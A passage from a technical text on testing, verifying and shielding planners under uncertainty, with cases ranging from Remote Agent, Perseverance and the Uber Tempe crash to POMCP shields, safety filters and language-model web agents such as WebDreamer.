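
| Part | Evidence that it works | How an error shows in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model or simulator | Its predictions match recorded outcomes, both one step ahead and at the full horizon | Plans keep failing in the same way, or the system makes no preparation for a common event |
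| Belief update | Recomputing beliefs from the log gives the same numbers, and events with a stated probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time | The system commits too early or too late, or acts as if it had forgotten something |
| Objective and constraints | Experts agree with the scores of worked examples, and a search for high-scoring outcomes finds none that people would reject | The system pursues the wrong result efficiently, or puts off the right one |
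| Search and time budget | Ten times as much planning time seldom changes the action, on the computer that the system will use | Actions vary between identical situations, or get worse when the computer is busy |
| Default policy | Replacing it with a different reasonable policy changes little | The system consistently neglects an option, as POMCP did on the bridge |
| Fallback | The system reaches a safe condition when testers make the planner fail, from every kind of state it may be in | Nothing shows in normal operation, and then the response to an emergency is late or missing |

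Errors in different parts can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the one-step Tiger planner opens a door after hearing a single sound, when it should listen again. Any of the three errors below would cause this, but each would produce different numbers in the log.

| Error | Belief after one sound | Calculated value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| None (the planner listens again) | 0.85 | −6.5 |
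| The model puts the accuracy of listening at 95% instead of 85% | 0.95 | +4.5 |
| The update counts every sound twice | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| The penalty for meeting the tiger is 50 instead of 100 | 0.85 | +1.0 |

The reviewer can find the faulty update by redoing the arithmetic, because a belief of 0.97 does not follow from an accuracy of 85%. Arithmetic won't expose the wrong accuracy in the model, since a belief of 0.95 does follow from an accuracy of 95%. The reviewer has to compare the model with the world, where about 850 of every 1,000 sounds are correct instead of 950. No measurement will reveal the wrong penalty, because someone has to decide how bad it is to meet a tiger. A POMCP search that stops too soon could also lead the agent to open the door early, even when the model, the belief and the penalty are all correct.

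To judge each part of the procedure separately, reviewers need a log that records beliefs and values as well as actions. If it recorded only actions, a reviewer who saw a door open too early would have at least four possible explanations. Even a complete log covers only the situations that occurred, so reviewers also need tests that create new situations.

### Testing a planner in deep space

NASA first gave an AI agent control of a spacecraft in 1999, when Remote Agent ran on Deep Space 1. Its planner received a set of goals and the spacecraft's current state, and typically had one to four hours to produce a plan. A separate program, the executive, carried out the plan and then requested the next one. If the executive could not recover from a fault, it abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into an idle state and requested a new plan starting from that state. The spacecraft could normally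 stay idle indefinitely without harm.

Nobody could inspect a plan before the spacecraft followed it, so the team had to judge the planner in advance. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes two automatic checks. The first tested whether the planner produced a plan in time. The second tested whether the plan obeyed the planner's own model and met a set of requirements written in formal logic, which spacecraft experts had first reviewed in English. The team included the requirements because checking plans against the model alone would have missed errors in the model.

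The testers described each situation by 20 parameters, such as the start time, the condition of the camera and the time needed to turn the spacecraft. They chose a few values for each parameter, which gave about 30 billion combinations, some of them impossible in practice. So they generated cases in which every possible pair of values appeared together at least once. They also added cases that differed from a standard situation in only one parameter, which made failures easier to diagnose. Running and analysing 289 cases still took six work-weeks, mostly because people had to update the tests and interpret the results.

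These two sets of tests found 88% of the known bugs that stopped the planner from finding a plan or made the plan incorrect, but only half of the known bugs in the planning engine and its interfaces. Testers found one bug by luck. Testing every pair of values had not revealed it because it depended on a particular combination of three: the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time until the next navigation session.

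Shortly before the flight, the mission's managers shortened the planning horizon from six days to two and removed five goals. Earlier tests had concentrated on variations of the original goals. The team then used its knowledge of the planner to identify 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at or around them. These cases exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at only 0.5% of possible start times.

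The planner had no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues write that they had no objective measure of its reliability and that the tests probably left gaps.

### What n runs without a failure prove

Random testing can provide such a measure. Suppose that a planner completes n simulated runs without failing. If its true failure rate is p per run, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

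(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the limit 3/n comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after a repair, because the repaired planner is a different program.

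The simulated robot that crossed a crowded hall in all 250 trials could still fail up to 1.2% of the time (3/n, where n is the number of trials). At that rate, another 250 trials would produce three failures on average.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that testers draw them at random from the situations the planner will face. Smith and his co-authors chose their 289 cases to provoke failures, so dividing 3 by 289 would not bound the failure rate in flight, even if every case had passed.

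Remote Agent shows how the assumption can fail. One of its developers, Nicola Muscettola, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing a bug that later appeared in space. Since the planner had no faults in flight, the bug must have been in another part of Remote Agent. If the flight had been one more draw from the same distribution as the ground runs, the chance of such a failure would have been around one in 1,000 or less. The team may have been very unlucky, but more likely flight conditions differed from ground conditions in some way that mattered. NASA officials said the experiment still met all its objectives.

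Rare conditions need tests of their own. If a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk in 1% of drives, a thousand random simulated drives will contain about ten such crossings. Even if the car handles all ten safely, its failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 26%. Testers can instead simulate 3,000 of these crossings. If the car handles them all safely, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 0.1%. Testers can then weight the result by how often the condition occurs in real driving.

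If the simulator leaves the condition out, no number of runs will help. A car that fails in half of the crossings with that condition fails in at least 0.5% of real drives, even if it never fails in three million simulated ones.

### Perseverance revises its own day

NASA's Perseverance rover began using its Onboard Planner for regular operations on Mars on 5 October 2023. Until then, operators sent the rover a fixed timetable with generous margins. They now send up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a permitted time window and any conditions, such as taking pictures only after a drive has finished. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that the planner takes the activities in order of priority and gives each one a slot that satisfies the constraints. It never changes an earlier placement within the same schedule. It commits only to activities that are about to start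 and replans if, for example, an activity fails or finishes much earlier than expected.

The engineers gave up some performance to make the planner easier to check. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that they replaced one calculation of heating times with a table so that step was guaranteed to finish, which let them prove that the whole scheduler always terminates. They also considered letting the planner adjust how far ahead it commits based on how long it expected planning to take, but decided that the improvement was not worth the additional software and testing.

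Replanning made it hard to choose tests, because small changes in temperature or activity length could lead to a different schedule. The team therefore mostly tested one capability at a time. In one case, activity C could run only if A succeeded and B finished, while D could run if C had finished or was not on the schedule. When the tester made A fail, the planner correctly dropped C and still carried out D.

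The team covered 154 requirements with 32 groups of tests. It found and resolved 57 anomalies, some by correcting the software and others by giving the operators a new rule. Several critical anomalies involved heating, where the planner depends on the rover's thermal system. The team also adapted plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars under the old method. These plans were closer to real work than situations invented by a tester. Most tests ran in a software simulation six times faster than real time, but the engineers measured the planner's speed on a testbed with the rover's type of computer.

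By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days and had computed a schedule 10,688 times. Chien, who worked on its development, reports very few anomalies and none that forced a return to fixed timetables. With no such return in 384 plans, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 0.8% per plan. Counting each of the 10,688 schedules as a separate trial would lower the limit to 0.03%, but schedules within one plan share the same goals and similar conditions, so they are not independent. Chien (2026), a conference talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, updates the totals to over 400 plans and 700 Martian days by December 2025.

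### A pedestrian with no history

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's automated driving system continually updated its motion plan to avoid the predicted paths of other objects. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor failures.

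To predict a path, the system classified an object, assigned a typical goal to that class and took the object's earlier positions into account. Whenever the classification changed, however, it stopped using the earlier positions. It changed its classification of the pedestrian many times:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
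| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The system could not estimate her speed from a single recorded position, so after most changes it predicted that she would stay where she was. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 5.9 metres in 4.2 seconds, which is more than the width of a lane on that road. Most of these forecasts would have been reasonable for an object that had only just appeared. A reviewer who saw them one at a time would have had little reason to object until the last two, but could see from the full list that something was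 going wrong several seconds earlier.

The speeds in the NTSB's table put the vehicle just under 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own limits on braking and on how quickly braking could build up. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the pedestrian within those limits.

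Other parts of the system were also at fault. It was not designed to account for jaywalking, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It relied on the human operator as a fallback. To avoid reacting violently to false alarms, it withheld emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when that could only make a collision less severe.

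The operator had been looking down towards her phone. METRO Magazine reports that the NTSB found her failure to monitor the road was the immediate cause, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators contributed. Discarding the object's history was therefore one of several failures. Uber later changed the system so that it keeps an object's history after reclassification and brakes hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

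A reviewer could have found the problem by reading the rule for updating tracks or by simulating one object that changes class halfway across a road, though that test is much easier to think of after the crash.

### Short procedures and concrete plans

One review of a procedure covers every situation in which the system uses it. Reading Perseverance's 10,688 schedules at ten minutes each would have taken about 1,800 hours, and the rover would have had to wait for an answer from Earth every time. The team instead examined one scheduling algorithm, and the operators specify the activities and constraints for each plan. When engineers fix an error in the algorithm, the fix applies to all later schedules.

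Agrawal and colleagues, who describe Crosscheck, a tool for explaining the rover's schedules, observe that when a scheduler puts an activity in an invalid place, users can usually work out the missing constraint by looking at the schedule. Finding out why an activity is missing from the schedule can be harder.

A plan also lets people without technical training object. A resident who sees that a delivery robot will cross a school playground at three in the afternoon can say no without knowing what a particle filter is. To raise the same objection to the planning procedure, someone has to notice that its constraints omit playgrounds. In the discussion of davidad's proposal, one objection is that people are poor at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. davidad replies that he is hopeful because the right concepts could make specifications surprisingly short,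 and several people could check each part, as programmers do with code.

His architecture also uses concrete plans to test the specification. Some of its AI systems would look for courses of events that satisfy every written requirement but that people would probably reject. The resident could then object to the playground route before any robot takes it, and the designers could add a constraint on all later routes. The architecture would also search the world model for predictions that surprise people, so that experts could notice a missing fact, such as that pedestrians sometimes cross where there is no crosswalk.

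## Rules and run-time checks on each action

Tests before deployment cannot cover every belief a replanner will hold, so engineers also check its actions while it runs. Mazzi and colleagues note that POMCP can handle large problems because it never represents its whole policy, but this also makes the policy hard to interpret and verify. They therefore use a log of the planner's past behavior to describe only the most important part of the policy, and then require the planner to follow that description.

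### Filling in the blanks

An expert often knows the form of a sensible rule but not the numbers in it. A warehouse robot should drive fast only if it is confident that the aisle is clear, but the expert may not know how confident. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, get the numbers from traces:

1. They run POMCP many times and record its beliefs and actions.
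2. An expert writes a rule with blanks, such as "drive fast if the probability of a clear aisle is at least x". The expert can add firm requirements, such as x ≥ 0.9.
3. A solver finds values for the blanks that meet every requirement and agree with as many of the recorded decisions as possible. If several values do equally well, it takes those closest to the recorded beliefs.
4. A program measures how far each remaining decision is from the rule and flags the distant ones.

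For Tiger, the expert's rule has two unknown thresholds, x and y. The agent should listen if neither door has a probability above x of hiding the reward, and open a door if its probability is at least y. The expert also requires y to be above 0.9. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, applied this rule to 1,000 runs of a badly tuned POMCP, and the solver returned x = 0.847 and y = 0.966. These are close to 0.85 and 0.97, the beliefs after one sound and after two matching sounds. The rule doesn't cover beliefs between the two thresholds because none occurred in the trace.

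Of the 2,659 decisions in the trace, 1,058 broke the rule. The program flagged 637 of these, which were exactly the decisions that an optimal policy would not have made. The other 421 were close to the thresholds. Almost a quarter of the decisions were wrong, but they did not distort the solver's result because the expert's requirement ruled out any threshold that would have justified opening a door after one sound or none.

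Mazzi and colleagues compared this method with isolation forest, a general program for finding unusual data points. They scored both by average precision, which is 1 if every real mistake ranks above every correct decision. When 0.04% of decisions were wrong, the rules scored 0.99 and isolation forest 0.06. When 24% were wrong, the scores were 0.99 and 0.33. Isolation forest looks for rare events and, unlike the rules, uses no expert knowledge, so the comparison mostly measures how much that knowledge helps.

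### Turning the rule into a shield

The same rule can block actions during operation. Before each search, the shield checks each possible action and keeps it if no rule covers it, if the current belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is close to one that does. POMCP then searches as usual, but its first action must be one the shield kept. If none remains, the agent takes a safe action that the designer chose in advance, which in Tiger is to listen.

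Closeness here means a Hellinger distance below 0.10. For two beliefs p and q, this distance is

H = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

and lies between 0 and 1. The beliefs 0.85 and 0.966 are 0.15 apart, so the shield blocks an agent that tries to open a door after one sound. It would allow the agent to open a door at 0.90, well short of the rule's threshold, but beliefs in Tiger jump from 0.85 to 0.97.

To test the shield, Mazzi and colleagues set POMCP's exploration constant c too low, so that the search settled on an action too early. This fault is hard to notice because it affects only some decisions. They extracted the rules from the faulty planner's traces, then ran the planner again with the shield.

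Their other test problem was velocity regulation. A robot follows a path of eight segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and can detect the level of obstruction only through a noisy sensor. At each of 35 points it chooses one of three speeds. Driving faster earns more reward but makes a collision more likely, and a collision carries a penalty of 100. The shield had a rule for the highest speed only.

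| Problem | c | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger | 80 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 4 |
| Tiger | 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Velocity regulation | 103 (correct) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Velocity regulation | 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| Velocity regulation | 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
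| Velocity regulation | 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

The Tiger figures are averages over 1,000 runs, and the others are averages over 100. In Tiger, the shield made up for the fault completely, but its rules covered all three actions and amounted to the whole optimal policy, so someone who could write them would hardly need the planner.

Velocity regulation is closer to a real use. The shield helped even with the correct setting, because POMCP occasionally ran too few simulations to detect the danger of driving fast. With increasingly wrong settings, the shield recovered about 70%, 20% and 4% of the lost return, though the 4% gain was too small to distinguish from chance. At the worst setting, POMCP also made many mistakes at the lower speeds, such as driving slowly along a clear path, and no rule covered those.

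### Putting a number on the risk

The 2023 version lets the expert limit risk directly. In velocity regulation, driving at the highest speed causes a collision with a probability of 2.8% on a clear segment, 11% on a lightly obstructed one and 25% on a heavily obstructed one. If the robot's belief gives these conditions probabilities p₀, p₁ and p₂, the risk is

0.028 p₀ + 0.11 p₁ + 0.25 p₂

The expert requires the rule's thresholds to keep this below 5%. For a planner with c set to 90, the solver returned a rule that allows the highest speed if p₀ is at least 0.910 or p₂ is at most 0.011. Of the 3,500 recorded decisions, 33 broke the rule, and the program flagged four. In one of those four, the robot drove at the highest speed when it assigned about equal probability to all three conditions, which meant a 13% risk of collision.

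Even when the risk of each action is limited, the risk over a whole journey can be high. A robot that accepted a 5% risk of collision at each of 35 points would have an 83% chance of at least one collision.

In a version of RockSample where sampling a bad rock carries a penalty of 100, the shield let the rover sample a rock only if it was at least 80% sure that the rock was good. With 2,048 simulations per move, POMCP without the shield broke this rule 237 times in 100 runs, and adding the shield raised its average return from 8.8 to 10.3. Without the shield, POMCP needed twice as many simulations to match that return.

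In the battery problem, the danger is several steps away. A robot must reach the next charging station, and each segment of the path has an 80% chance of using up one unit of charge. If the station is three segments away and the robot leaves with two units, it has a 64% chance of running out after two segments, and so a 36% chance of arriving. The expert writes such probabilities into the rule, and the shield makes the robot recharge whenever its chance of arriving is below about 99%. With c far too low, the shield raised the average return from 30.3 to 42.5. The shield still checks only the next action, and the lookahead comes from the probabilities the expert worked out.

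Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that expert-written rules are prone to bias and that the method does not work where nobody knows the problem's structure beforehand.

### Shields computed from a model

A program can also derive a shield from the model, without an expert's rule or any traces. The method of Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, works as follows:

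1. An engineer lists the states that the system must never enter and the goal states that it must reach.
2. Before operation, a program considers sets of states the system might be in. It finds those from which some policy is certain to reach the goal and certain to avoid the forbidden states. Together they form the winning region.
3. During operation, the shield takes every state in the current belief, however improbable, and works out which sets of states each action could lead to.
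4. It removes any action that could lead outside the winning region.

In one example, a robot on a slippery grid tries to move one square but goes two squares 20% of the time. It is in either the second or the third square of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving east from the third square could take it into the obstacle, so the shield removes that action, and would do so even if the chance of slipping were one in a million.

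This standard is too strict for some problems. In the Tiger problem, any sound can be wrong, so no policy is certain to avoid the tiger and find the reward. The winning region is therefore empty, and the shield allows no actions.

Sheng and colleagues built their shields into POMCP in two ways. One version removes unsafe actions only at the root of the search tree, before the search begins. The other checks every action POMCP tries in its simulations. The table gives the average return over ten runs, with the average number of visits to forbidden states in brackets.

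| Problem | No shield | Shield at the root only | Shield throughout the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, 9 by 9 grid | 974 (1.9) | 939 (0) | 964 (0) |
| Manage fuel, 12 by 12 grid | −199 (192.1) | −248 (0) | 934 (0) |
| Collect rocks, 9 by 9 grid | 1,008 (1.9) | −119 (0) | 540 (0) |

A shield applied only at the root of the search tree kept the robot safe, but the robot sometimes achieved almost nothing. The search still simulates unsafe actions further down the tree and credits the first action with their rewards, even though the shield will block those actions when the robot tries to take them. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) criticise this mismatch between the future a robot plans for and what it will later do in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*. The planner that never harvests its crop has the same mismatch.

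Ten runs without a forbidden state are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The proof assumes that the belief includes every state the system might be in, but POMCP's belief is only a sample and may miss an improbable one. The shield could then approve an action that is unsafe in that state.

The program did not finish computing the winning region within an hour for three of the nine problems, including the two larger ones in the table. Sheng and colleagues therefore divided each problem into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and worked backwards from the part containing the goal. The table shows results for these divided shields, which handled a problem with 1.2 million states. Dividing a problem can rule out some safe moves, because the program considers each room separately and can miss a safe route that leaves a room and comes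 back.

### A way back before every input

A car or a robot arm has a continuous range of inputs, so a shield cannot go through them one by one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use model predictive control as the check instead. Their predictive safety filter stands between the machine and the source of its inputs, which may be a planner, a learning algorithm or a human driver. At each step:

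1. The filter receives a proposed input.
2. It searches for a sequence of N inputs that obeys every constraint, ends in a terminal set and starts as close as possible to the proposed input.
3. If the sequence starts with exactly the proposed input, that input passes. Otherwise, the filter applies the first input of the sequence instead.
4. If no such sequence exists, the filter follows the rest of the last backup it found. When that runs out, the system is in the terminal set, where a simple controller can keep it safe.

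In the doubling system from model predictive control, the next state is 2x + u and the terminal set is the states up to 1. If a planner at x = 0.5 proposes u = 1, the filter instead applies u = 0, the closest input to the proposed one that still lets the system return to the terminal set. If the planner proposes u = −0.5, the filter passes it unchanged.

The filter is generally easier to design than a full controller because it does not have to perform the task well. It also requires less of the terminal set than ordinary model predictive control does. The simple controller must keep the system within its limits, but the system may leave the terminal set. Recursive feasibility can therefore fail, so the filter keeps its last backup.

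When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the constraints along the predicted path, much as tube MPC does, so that the real system stays within its limits with a chosen probability. This works only if the description of the uncertainty is right. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. Recovery also has to be physically possible, and the doubling system cannot recover once it has passed 1. Recent work, such as *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), extends these filters to learned models.

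### Risk limits inside the search

Designers usually discourage accidents by giving them a large penalty in the reward. They then have to use trial and error to find a penalty that produces an acceptable accident rate. *ConstrainedZero*, by Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, lets the designer set the rate directly, such as a 1% chance of failure over the whole run.

ConstrainedZero trains a neural network beforehand to estimate the value of a belief, the most promising actions and the probability of a later failure. The search then estimates both a value and a failure probability for every action in the tree. If the chance of failing now is p and the chance of failing later is p′, the total is p + (1 − p)p′. For example, 1% now and 2% later give a total of 2.98%. The search prefers the most valuable action among those whose failure probability is below the limit.

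Early in a search, the estimates are rough and every action may appear to exceed the limit, so the planner adjusts the limit at each belief. It raises the limit when the latest estimate is above it and lowers it when the estimate is below it, but never sets it lower than the designer's figure. With a target of 1%, a step up is 99 times as large as a step down. The planner also caps the limit so that at least one action is always available.

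Moss and colleagues tested this on Light Dark, on a system that keeps aircraft apart, and on underground carbon dioxide storage, where any leak counts as a failure. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed.

| Planner | Light Dark (target 1%) | Aircraft (target 1%) | Carbon dioxide (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| With a fixed limit | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Without the neural network | 1% | 32% | 100% |

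Oddly, the planner with a rigid limit was much less safe. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit can be too strict or too lax because it does not adjust to what the search finds. The full planner's results are consistent with its targets but do not prove that it meets them, since the true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% after one failure in 100 runs, or 3% after none. The adjustable limit is not guaranteed either, because the planner will exceed it if every action looks too risky. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the network learns from simulated data, so the size of its real-world errors is unknown.

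Their own planner removes unsafe actions from the tree and also corrects the averages above them. Suppose ten simulations pass through an action. Four continue with a move that later proves unsafe and return 50, and the other six return 10. Without the correction, the action's average would be 26, which would make it look better than it is. The correct average is 10, because the planner will never make the unsafe move.

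Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, have the planner minimize a cost measure based on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead of setting a limit. CVaR is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Suppose one action always has a cost of 10, and another has a 5% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise has no cost. The second has a lower average cost, 5. But half of its worst 10% of outcomes have a cost of 100 and the rest have none, so its CVaR is 50. A planner that minimizes CVaR therefore chooses the first action, whose CVaR is 10.

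The iterated version replaces the average in Bellman's equation with CVaR at every step of the tree, so the caution compounds. With a 10% tail, a plan two steps deep depends on roughly the worst 1% of futures, and after ten steps those futures are too rare for any practical sample to represent. For the same reason, one term in the paper's error bound grows tenfold with each further step.

Pariente and Indelman applied the idea to POMCPOW and a related planner, giving each four seconds per step. Over 200 runs, it lowered the iterated CVaR by 17% and 37% in Laser Tag and by 35% and 51% in Light Dark. They estimated this measure from five sampled outcomes per step, so the "worst 10%" was the worst of the five. They compared the planners only on this measure, so the results don't show how much the caution reduces average performance.

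### What gets past the checks

A check that uses the planner's own belief will repeat the planner's mistakes. Of the three errors that made the Tiger planner open a door after a single sound, a shield with the learned threshold of 0.966 stops only one:

| Error in the planner | Belief after one sound | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty for meeting the tiger is 50 instead of 100 | 0.85 | blocks the action |
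| The model puts the accuracy of listening at 95% instead of 85% | 0.95 | allows it, as close enough to the rule |
| The update counts every sound twice | 0.97 | allows it |

In all three cases, the tiger is behind the door 15% of the time. The check would need its own source of information to catch the other two errors. The golf cart's emergency brake had one, because it responded to how close a person was, regardless of the planner's belief about that person's intentions.

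Blocking an action helps only if there is something safe to do instead. Mazzi and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that most problems have a safe action, and in Tiger the agent can always listen again. A car at motorway speed has no such action, since braking hard and carrying on can both cause a crash. A winning region or terminal set prevents this by keeping the system where a safe continuation exists. A rule that depends only on the current belief may block an action when no safe one is left.

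Checking that each action is allowed doesn't ensure progress either. Sheng and colleagues' shield keeps the goal reachable, but it doesn't make the planner pursue it. The planner with the three-day window could harvest its crop on any day, so it would stay in the winning region every day, and the shield would let it wait forever.

A written rule may allow more than its author intended. In velocity regulation, the rule for the highest speed had two conditions joined by "or", and the 5% limit applied only to a belief exactly at both thresholds. A robot that gives a segment a 99% chance of being lightly obstructed and a 1% chance of being heavily obstructed satisfies the second condition. The shield therefore lets it drive at full speed, even though its risk of collision is 11% by the expert's formula.

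## Language-model agents that decide one step at a time

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a search engine, a command line or a mouse pointer. The model writes a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text. The designer can let the model choose each request after reading the last result, or make it write down its steps before it reads any results.

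### Two ways to run an agent

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for step-by-step agents. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning, calls one tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. In a plan-then-execute agent, the model first writes a list of steps or a short program, which the software then carries out. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, similarly distinguishes iterative planning from global planning, in which the agent writes one plan and never adjusts it.

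A step-by-step agent has the same outer loop as a receding-horizon planner, and its policy is also implicit. But it usually has no simulator, does not compare the predicted values of different actions, and works from the history instead of a belief (a probability for each hidden state). In the Tiger problem, after the agent hears the tiger on the left twice, its log would contain "left, left" and perhaps a remark about the sounds, but not the 0.97 probability that the tiger is on the left.

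Such an agent is closer to POMCP's default policy than to its planner, because it picks an action from the history without searching. The network may do something like lookahead internally, but not as a separate part that an engineer can inspect or give more time.

Some agents come closer to a receding-horizon planner. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes one that helps engineers find faults in chips. It writes a numbered plan for the whole task, carries out one step, and passes the result to a second prompt that revises the remaining steps, up to a limit of 15. Like a model predictive controller, it replans a single sequence without branches, but it has no explicit model or values. Its designers had to word the prompt carefully to stop it from rewriting completed steps.

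### Simulating a click before making it

WebDreamer, a web agent that Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, modelled on model predictive control, adds the missing simulator. A language model plays that part:

1. The agent proposes several actions for the current page and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change.
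3. A language model rates each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages the ratings over several simulations.
4. The agent performs the action with the highest average, looks at the real page, and starts again.

Simulation is useful on the web because many actions are irreversible. An agent that searches by clicking on the real site might have to place an order to find out what the order button does. In a sandbox, tree search can reset the site and repeat its earlier clicks to return to a page, but it can't do that on a live website.

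The table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the language model. The reactive agent chooses each action without simulating anything.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search with real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (sandbox) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live (live sites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |

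GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison between the columns matters more than the scores themselves. On any single benchmark, WebDreamer's gain over the reactive agent could be luck. Across all three, WebDreamer completed 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent completed 88, a difference that is harder to explain by luck. On the sandbox's shopping site, a task took an average of 88 seconds with the reactive agent, 179 with WebDreamer and 786 with tree search.

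WebDreamer looked only one action ahead, because that worked best. When Gu and colleagues extended the horizon to two and three steps, WebDreamer still beat the reactive agent but by less, as often happens when an agent plans further ahead with a faulty model. To simulate a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page it has only imagined, and it tended to propose helpful-looking actions that the imagined page did not offer. Every path then looked plausible, and the scores no longer distinguished them.

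Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the simulation and asked the model to rate the candidate actions directly. They also trained a much smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, and it came within two percentage points of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks. Chae and colleagues (2025) worked on a similar idea at the same time, with world models trained on small amounts of data from particular sites. A reviewer can test a separate world model by comparing its predicted pages with the real ones.

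### How often to write a new plan

Replanning at every step can make a language model perform worse, whereas it only makes an exact planner slower. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at every step, every two steps, every four and so on, or never. They ran each version 100 times on Crafter, a survival game that resembles Minecraft, and on a maze-like graph that the agent could see only locally. In both, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned at every step, which is how they classify ReAct, or never planned. They found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure, although the best interval varied.

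The agent that planned at every step also backtracked most in the graph task, so the likely cause is that successive plans disagree. Suppose there are exits five steps to the left and five to the right. An agent that picks one and sticks to it gets out in 5 steps. If its plans are so noisy that each new one picks an exit at random, it wanders back and forth and needs 25 steps on average. Keeping an old plan for a while has value even if the plan is no better than its replacement. (Both environments waited while the agent was thinking. In one that didn't, frequent planning would look worse still.)

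When told to plan only when necessary, the model usually planned always or never, but training it to do so worked. In Crafter, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on examples and then by reinforcement learning, slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model without this training and wrote 85% less text.

A sensible trigger for replanning is evidence that the current plan rests on a mistake. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests this with an agent that works alongside a partner, keeps an explicit belief about what the partner is doing, and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts it. These are the results in one setting:

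| When the agent replans | Replans per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts the belief | 2 | 1,533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1,490 |
| A second language model advises it | 119 | 1,480 |
| The partner finishes a subtask or picks up a relevant item | 169 | 1,510 |

The rewards are nearly equal, so at least 40 of the 43 scheduled replans had no benefit. Those calls also require more computation as a task goes on. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that robots controlled by language models send their accumulated history with each request, which makes replanning slower and less predictable the longer they run.

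One round of replanning can still help a lot if the first plan was a guess. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents that explored a website and then revised their plan completed significantly more of their subgoals. Comparing the plans with a human-written one would still have favored the original versions, because the share of steps that matched exactly fell after revision, from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language.

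### Deciding before reading

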